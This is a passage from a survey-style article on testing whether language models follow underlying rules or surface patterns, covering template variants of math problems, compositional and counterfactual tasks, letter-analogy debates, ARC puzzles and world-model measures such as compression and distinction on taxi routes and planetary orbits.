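A model would pass a test made up only of irrelevant additions if it ignored every sentence that seemed out of place. Golsefid also wrote problems with an impossible premise, which a model should point out. The three larger models did this in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a number. So o4-mini's good score on problems with irrelevant sentences doesn't show that it can tell which sentences matter.

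### Searching for the variants that fail

Długosz and colleagues think the drop in performance on random variants makes models look worse than they are, while Mondorf and colleagues complain that random variants make models look more robust than they are. If a model fails on 1% of a template's variants, a random sample of 50 will contain no failures about 60% of the time.

Their method, *logic-preserving difficulty scaling*, searches a template for the variants that give a particular model the most trouble. It first needs a measure of trouble. The researchers take 200 variants that the model answered correctly and record the average activity inside the network while it wrote each response. For a new variant, they measure how far the activity h lies from these 200:

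D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here μ is the average of the 200, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction, so a deviation increases D more in a direction where correct responses vary little. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response had a higher D than a right one about 80% of the time.

The search then goes through 15 rounds:

1. Start from one variant and make new ones by changing one slot at a time, along with a few random variants.
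2. Use a quick estimate, based only on the wording of the problem, to choose which of them to try.
3. Run the model on those and calculate D for each response.
4. Keep the 16 variants with the highest D and start the next round from them.

After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B failed every one of the 16 surviving variants for the typical template.

To compare the search with random sampling, Mondorf and colleagues measured accuracy on all the variants the search had tried, up to 3,840 per template, and on an equal number of random ones. Relative to the original questions, accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B fell by 17.6% with the search and by 9.7% with random variants. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model from Alibaba, it fell by 9.0% and 2.2%. Across all their models and datasets, which also included problems in finance and engineering, the drop was at most five times larger with the search. Llama 3.1 70B had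 the smallest drop, 2.3%.

The variants found by the search share the template's formula but may differ in difficulty. D depends only on the model's response, so it can't distinguish a variant with awkward arithmetic from one where an unusual name affected the response. A search through the cooking template might move from sums like Sophia's to sums like Claire's. Mondorf and colleagues report that responses with a moderate D typically contained small arithmetic errors, while those with a high D often went badly wrong. The allowed values limit the size of the numbers, but the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic also came from modest ranges and still affected results. Letting the search change only names and foods would remove most of this doubt, because the arithmetic would be identical in every variant.

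Even if the difficulty were equal, the drop found by searching would not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find failures. It tests the stronger claim that the model gets *every* variant right, which a single failure refutes. A random sample can miss that failure, but its average better estimates how often the model will fail on problems drawn from the same template.

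### When the generator becomes training data

The strongest models score too high on grade-school templates for the test to measure much. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the variants in 2024, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the test as saturated for Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which were current in early 2026. How to interpret such scores depends on the models' training data.

A program that can check answers is useful for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, for example, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained models this way on Sudoku, arithmetic puzzles and word problems. Apple published both its templates and their variants, so later developers could have trained on them too, on purpose or by accident.

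This problem differs from ordinary contamination, which the variants expose because a model that has memorised the original answer will fail when the numbers change. A model trained on many variants of the cooking problem could learn to recognise the words "peel" and "sauté" and apply n/p + (n/b) × t to whatever numbers it finds. It would get every variant right, but it would also use that formula if the question asked only how long the peeling takes. Success on new numbers from a familiar template therefore can't distinguish this shortcut from the ability to read a problem and work out its structure.

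A better test keeps whole templates out of the training data. Mondorf and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on variants it had got wrong. They sorted the training variants by D into three equal groups and trained a separate copy of the model on each. On templates that none of the copies had trained on, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the group with the lowest D, to 81.1% with the middle group and to 83.0% with the highest. Memorised formulas would not have helped with new templates, so the models must have learned something more general. What they learned may still be specific to short word problems in the style of GSM8K, since all the templates came from GSM8K.

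Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 templates that they did not use for testing. The model became slightly better at other problems with one added clause, but worse at problems with two.

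## Familiar rules with unfamiliar content or in new combinations

A model that has learned the rules behind the answers should be able to handle larger changes to a problem than new names and numbers in a template. Researchers have tested this in two ways. In *recombination tests*, they leave certain combinations of familiar parts out of the training data, then test the model on those combinations. In *substitution tests*, they keep an abstract relation but replace the things it usually applies to, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10.

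### New combinations of known parts

Anyone who learns the made-up verb "to dax" will understand "dax twice" at once. To find out whether neural networks can do the same, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a language of 13 words that form 20,910 commands. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example:

"jump opposite left and walk thrice" → turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk

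They trained recurrent networks of 180 designs, all of which read a command word by word, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the best design on each test.

| Commands in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only on its own | 90.3% |
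| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | 1.2% |

The random split hid the weakness, as it did with the stars and moons. The networks probably did better with "turn left" than with "jump" because they had seen the action of turning left within longer sequences, in commands such as "walk left", but had seen the action of jumping only as the answer to the single word "jump".

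A network that has seen "jump" only on its own has no evidence that it combines with other words in the same way as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should need only a few examples to see that the rule covers "jump". These networks did generalize, but they needed many more.

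High accuracy didn't mean that a network had learned the simple rule. In one run of the "turn left" test, the network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else.

Later designs did better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement over other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on the early results, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports that an OpenAI model scored at least 99% on every version of the test when it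 was given 14 worked examples and prompted to break each command into simpler ones.

That success doesn't answer the original question, because "jump twice" appears many times in the web text the model was trained on, even if the worked examples leave it out. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and Lake and Baroni themselves warned that a special-purpose copying mechanism might solve it without helping on other problems.

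In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had models translate sentences closer to ordinary English into logical formulas, and tested 21 kinds of generalization. Some used a familiar sentence structure but put a familiar word in a position where it had not appeared in training. Others required a new structure. For example, "the cake on the plate" might appear only as the object of a sentence in training, then as the subject in the test. New structures were harder for the models than new placements of words. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests this is because new placements only require a model to fill slots in fixed templates.

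Some of the low scores on COGS also came from the notation that models had to use for a sentence's meaning. Logicians can write the same meaning in several notations, but COGS accepts only one. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of that notation that strongly affect the scores. A model could therefore have learned how the parts of a sentence combine and still have failed because it had trouble with the notation.

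### Familiar rules with unfamiliar content

Substitution tests became popular with language models because nobody can easily control which combinations those models have seen. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the "world", meaning the conditions under which the answer must be worked out. They kept the task the same and changed w, whereas an ordinary test set varies x.

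In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine with three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. The procedure is the same except that the solver carries at nine instead of ten. Ten other tasks followed this pattern. In one, the model had to read programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In others, it had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or find guitar chords on retuned strings.

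A model might fail such a task because it ignored the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question about each changed world, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

All four models tested, current in early 2023, did consistently worse under the changed conditions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, and the models that did best under the usual conditions tended to do best under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some transferable skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

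They admit that the two versions may differ in difficulty. Numbers in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But difficulty of this kind can't explain the pattern across bases, and familiarity fits it better. Every model did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though base 8 makes numbers longer still and base 16 needs six extra symbols. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training text probably contained more numbers in those bases.

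The case is weaker for melodies. The models had to name a certain note of a well-known tune, sometimes in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new key, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step would suggest that the model had tied the tune to its usual key. That is a fair point about what the model stored, but a model that gets the second step wrong may still understand how keys work.

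### The dispute over letter puzzles

The argument about letter analogies, which the first section used as an example of unequal difficulty, began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022). Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" (Most people say i j k m.) GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. The researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being trained on such problems.

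Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting training data, so they rearranged the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. They printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the alphabets, including the normal one.

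| Solver | Simplest puzzles | Puzzles with three added complications |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly, and the alphabet made little difference.

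Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked robust analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues objected that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting. They tested this in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* by letting a version of GPT-4 write and run code to look up the letters' positions in the alphabet. It then did about as well as people. Their count of its errors implies it solved 67% of puzzles with a step of one letter and 50% of those with a step of two.

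The two versions differed in more than the ability to count, however. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, which may account for some of the improvement. One result does suggest that counting mattered. On ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two, the version with code used code to measure the step only once, on the one puzzle it got right.

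Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To find the letter after b, a solver only has to read the next letter in the printed alphabet. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, it was always right, and when they asked for the previous letter, it was right at least 97% of the time.

The two sides largely agree on the scores but disagree about whether the altered puzzles are as easy as the originals. Lewis and Mitchell point to what the puzzle logically requires, and Webb and colleagues to what GPT-4 needed to solve it. The steady human scores show that a shuffled alphabet makes the puzzle no harder for people, but a language model may have only some of the abilities that go together in people. On the other hand, nobody could test a claim of analogical reasoning if its defenders could blame every failure on some other missing skill. That explanation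 is convincing only if the score recovers when the model is given the missing skill. Webb and colleagues did this for shuffled letters, with the complication about written reasoning, but not for the symbols, where the models had done worst.

Lewis and Mitchell also used a task that doesn't involve counting positions in an alphabet, in which the solver fills the gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. Webb and colleagues had always put the gap in the last position. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, so it had not misread the layout. But the original version may be unusually easy for a language model, because it can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's or people's accuracy, so unfamiliar content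 doesn't always lower a model's score.

Swapping the order of two possible answers adds no demand to a task. Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two short stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders. Eighteen problems is a small sample, but Webb and colleagues' own data contained the same bias. All of these results come from models from 2022 and 2023, which answered without written reasoning except in the test with code. They are therefore weak evidence about current models, which do reason before they answer.

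A tester can also avoid arguments about added difficulty by making the unfamiliar problem easier. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. But it failed on a board one move from the solution, and assigned a probability of more than 97% to its first wrong moves.

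Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably never started from such a board. It had often finished from one, because every training solution passes through such boards near its end. Bhatia's model learned only this puzzle, so the experiment shows how a strange gap can arise but not how common such gaps are in large models.

### What to compare a model with

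People also reason worse about unfamiliar content. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choices are the A and the 7, but most people choose the A and the 4, or only the A. When the rule has the same logic but is about beer drinkers having to be of legal age, most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the child's drink.

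In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that language models, too, reason better when the content supports the logic. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models were right more often on their logic problems when the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of a premise has no bearing on what follows from it.

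If a model's performance drops in the way people's does, that is evidence against the claim that its answers follow the structure, but not against the claim that it reasons as people do. A model with no drop would be less like people in this respect. The human drop shows only that people's answers also depend partly on surface features.

Hodel and West used their human participants more modestly, to confirm that the altered puzzles were valid, which is probably the safest use. If people can solve the altered version from the same instructions, the instructions are clear enough and the answer key matches what people take the question to mean. Their success doesn't show that the two versions are equally difficult for a model. Wu and colleagues tested no people. They suggest that people could adapt to the changed worlds given enough time, which is plausible for base 9 but still a guess.

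### Checking the rule as well as the answer

In all these tests, a solver might still get the right answer from the wrong rule. One way to check is to ask the solver to state the rule, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence* (title shortened) did with abstract grid puzzles.

The puzzles belong to a family that began with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules draw on ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry. In this sense, ARC tests whether a solver can recombine ideas from everyday experience.

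ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 such puzzles, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models on grids written as tables of numbers, one for each colour. On first attempts, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles and people solved 73%.

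They then sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, a similarly contrived rule gave the right answer.

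When the models could also use Python, about 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap may be smaller than the reported one.

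People saw pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with tables of numbers. They also don't call the unintended rules incorrect. A few examples never determine a single rule, so the "right" answer to the new grid depends on which rule people find natural. The puzzles therefore measure agreement with human ideas of simplicity as well as the ability to find a rule.

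The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases they examined, which makes the rules useful evidence but doesn't show what happened inside the model. The rules also varied between runs. When they ran a subset of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles they could compare.

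When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, their answers alone understated their ability to abstract rather than overstating it. With Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, so they could state the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

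Using more test grids for each puzzle also helps separate rules, since a rule that works on one grid by luck will probably fail on others. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles around the same 16 concepts. They produced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

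If a model with 63.5% accuracy solved every grid in a puzzle when it found the rule and none when it didn't, it would get all ten grids right on 63.5% of puzzles. If its errors were spread randomly across grids, it would get all ten right on about 1%. The actual result is between these two figures, so the models often solved some grids in a puzzle and failed on others. Some of those failures may be copying mistakes, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

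*ConceptARC at Scale* also examines the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar activity even when their rules and scenes were quite different. Puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", did not group together as clearly. So the models represented something general across puzzles, but mostly not the concepts people had used to organise the puzzles.

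### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, no longer separate the best models. The winning program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the test puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (results page, *Claude Opus 5*). High scores on these grids don't show which rules a model used. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models have adapted to the standard way of writing the grids as numbers.

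ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, makes more of the problem new. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. At least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games. As of May, every leading model tested still scored below 1%.

In May 2026 the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since far surpassed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results. These two models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how the actions fitted together. They also mistook new games for old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.

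The third kind of error was keeping a wrong theory after it had led to a win. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was about pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level was so simple that the wrong theory also worked. The model kept a version of that theory on the second level and got stuck.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the same results page. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each obtained with a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on the model's maker. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features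 OpenAI designed to manage the information in the model's context.

Both scores come from the same model on the same games, so the 37-point gap can't come from a difference in what Astra had learned. Much of its failure under the Standard harness probably came from losing track of a long game. The foundation sensibly uses the 62.7% to compare models, because the higher score partly reflects OpenAI's software. But the lower score may be a misleading measure of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, since it also depends on how well the model handles a long record of its own moves.

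## Whether a model treats equivalent histories alike

A record of past moves usually contains more than a player needs to continue. On a grid of two-way streets, a driver who goes one block north and then one block east reaches the same corner as a driver who goes east and then north, and both can make the same journeys from there. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can follow, whatever history led to it. Here the state is the corner, and the order of the turns is a surface feature.

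A model that has learned the street map should treat histories that end at the same corner alike and distinguish those that end at different corners. This resembles invariance under transformations, but listing the harmless changes requires knowing the map. For example, "east, north" isn't a legal route if the street leading east from the starting corner is closed.

### Telling states apart by what can follow

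The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, defines states through continuations. Two histories s and t are equivalent if

for every continuation x, s followed by x is legal exactly when t followed by x is legal.

Two histories belong to the same class if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If the number of classes is finite, the smallest machine that can keep track of what is legal has exactly one state for each class. So for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

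That continuation may have to be several moves long. Suppose the grid has four corners in each row. A driver can leave the second or third corner of a middle row in all four directions, so checking only the next move can't distinguish them. Checking two moves can, because "east, east" is legal from the second corner but runs off the grid from the third.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show that testing whether a model's next move is legal can be misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a program that tracks the board from one that doesn't.

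### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea and applied them to models trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gives a starting point and a destination, followed by the turns as compass directions. Two of their three datasets used the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from 2014. One connected these points by the shortest route, and the other by the shortest route after adding random traffic delays. The third dataset contained random walks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next turn.

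*Compression* tests whether a model treats equivalent histories alike. The researchers take two partial routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. The model generates 30 continuations of one route, using only turns it gives a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the model gives any of those turns a probability of 1% or less when the same continuation follows the other route.

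*Distinction* uses two routes that end in different states, so some continuations are valid after one route but not the other. Its *recall* is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Its *precision* is the share of the continuations the model treats this way that are in fact valid after only one of the routes.

The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue. They always left a legal route to the destination.

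| Training routes | Top choice is a legal turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

All three models look almost perfect on legal turns, though those scores are rounded. Without detours, between 96% and 99% of their rides were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

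With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, that model's share of valid rides fell by 30 points. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 32% of rides of that length would contain at least one detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride invalid.

Some of its low scores have another explanation, though. The measures count every legal route as correct, but the model was trained only on shortest routes. Those routes never include a legal turn away from the destination, so a model that predicts the data well should give such a turn almost no probability. A model with a perfect map could therefore have low distinction recall if it had learned to use the map only for shortest routes. That wouldn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

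The training data mattered as much in Othello, a board game in which different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model finished only 66% of its games legally.

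Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Two different lists of clues can leave the same seating plans possible, so a model should accept the same further clues after both. The compression score measures whether it does. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 0.40, but their table gives 0.53 for a version of Qwen. All eight models are now several generations old.

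### A missing map, or a lost position?

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but still failed half the compression pairs. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one whenever the model made an illegal turn. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the program drew a much better map. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that its errors were more than occasional slips.

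The compression score of 0.50 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a pair fails if any one of its comparisons fails. If the 30 continuations average 40 turns, each pair involves 1,200 comparisons. With independent errors, half the pairs would fail even if only one comparison in 1,700 went wrong. The score also depends heavily on the 1% threshold. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.01%, the same model scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it scored 1.00 on compression.

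Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, came to a different conclusion by examining this model's internal activity, from which they could read the taxi's current intersection. In all 146 compression pairs they examined, the activity encoded the same, correct intersection for both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test, so those failures did not occur because the model represented the two routes as ending in different places.

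Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to what happened later in the ride. Random walks double back, so training rides typically began about 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs of points used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. When a ride was long and the destination was still far away, the model's internal signal for the current position grew weak, and signals for other intersections could interfere with it. Moving the destination farther away, with the two routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the ordinary compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

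The random-walk model seems to have had an accurate map but lost track of its location on unusual journeys. The finding that detours cause failures still stands, but the explanation changes. Many test rides were harder to follow than those in training, contrary to the premise that they were equally difficult.

This defence doesn't apply to the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from one model's activity and 17.1% from the other's, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model. An incomplete map remains a good explanation for those two models.

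Longer or different training also improves the scores. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at its whole input at every step, so it doesn't have to condense the past into a summary of the present state. They trained new models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They also trained some of these models to predict their own next internal state from the current one and the next turn.

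| Training objective | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |
| Several turns ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns ahead, another method | 0.32 | 87% |

The model in the last row scored half as well on compression as the model trained only on the next turn, yet it handled detours slightly better. Compression may therefore be a poor guide to which of two fairly good models will navigate better, even though it separated the random-walk model from the two much worse ones.

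### Learning new tasks from a few examples

These tests all examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study how a trained model handles a new task. Someone who knows a city's map and hears that parking is free at a certain corner will assume it is free whichever route they take there. Similarly, a model that organises its knowledge by state should apply what it learns about a state to every history that leads there, and this tendency would be part of its inductive bias.

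Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of histories, each with the label of the state where it ends.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, each time starting from the original model.

The predictions have no single right answer, because nothing in the examples determines the label of a state that they leave out. The researchers look instead at which histories receive the same prediction. Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the model makes for history x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are

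respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ), for x and x′ in the same state,

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ), for x and x′ in different states,

where the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of histories.

A toy model on the street grid shows how they work. Suppose it uses only the first move of a history. In each round, we fine-tune it on two long histories. One starts north and ends at the corner one block north and one block east, which we call F. The other starts east and ends back at the starting corner, S. The toy model then gives F's label to every history that starts north and S's label to every history that starts east. The table shows its predictions for four short histories under each possible labelling.

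| History | True end | F = 0, S = 0 | F = 0, S = 1 | F = 1, S = 0 | F = 1, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, east | F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| east, north | F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| north, south | S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| east, west | S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two histories that end at F get the same prediction in two of the four rounds, and so do the two that end at S. The score for respecting state is therefore 4/8, or 0.5. Four pairs of histories end in different states, which gives 16 comparisons over the four rounds. The predictions agree in 12 of them, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

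A model that used the map would score 1 for respecting state. It would score 0.5 for distinguishing state, because F and S have the same label in half the rounds. A model that always answered 0 would also score 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

One test of the probe used a very simple world, a line of five positions on which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. Every model always predicted a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Since both learned from the same kind of data, the network's design seems to make some difference.

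In Othello, the transformer previously trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting state, no better than an untrained one, and it scored lower for distinguishing state. But the training helped when the task was to say which player had more pieces on the board. The trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. A low score on the probe, which uses arbitrary labels and only 100 examples, doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the board.

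Models were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same next moves were legal on both. In Myhill-Nerode terms, they tended to group histories by continuations of length one, which are all that training on next-move prediction directly rewards. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, which also had an accurate map, so a model with this tendency can still have finer knowledge of the state.

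### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment applies the same approach to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of that state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

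They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law is

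F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

To check the method, the researchers gave the true state to a simple program that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. The formula search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the search can work. But the program received the masses directly, while the transformer couldn't infer a light planet's mass from the positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion depends on both masses. The recovered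 formula was again wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

Three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested, with mostly poor results. The prompt gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values without labelling the values as forces. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, so the poor results may only mean that they did not recognise that it applied here.

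### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford argue that the orbit model failed because of three of its makers' design choices, and they change each one.

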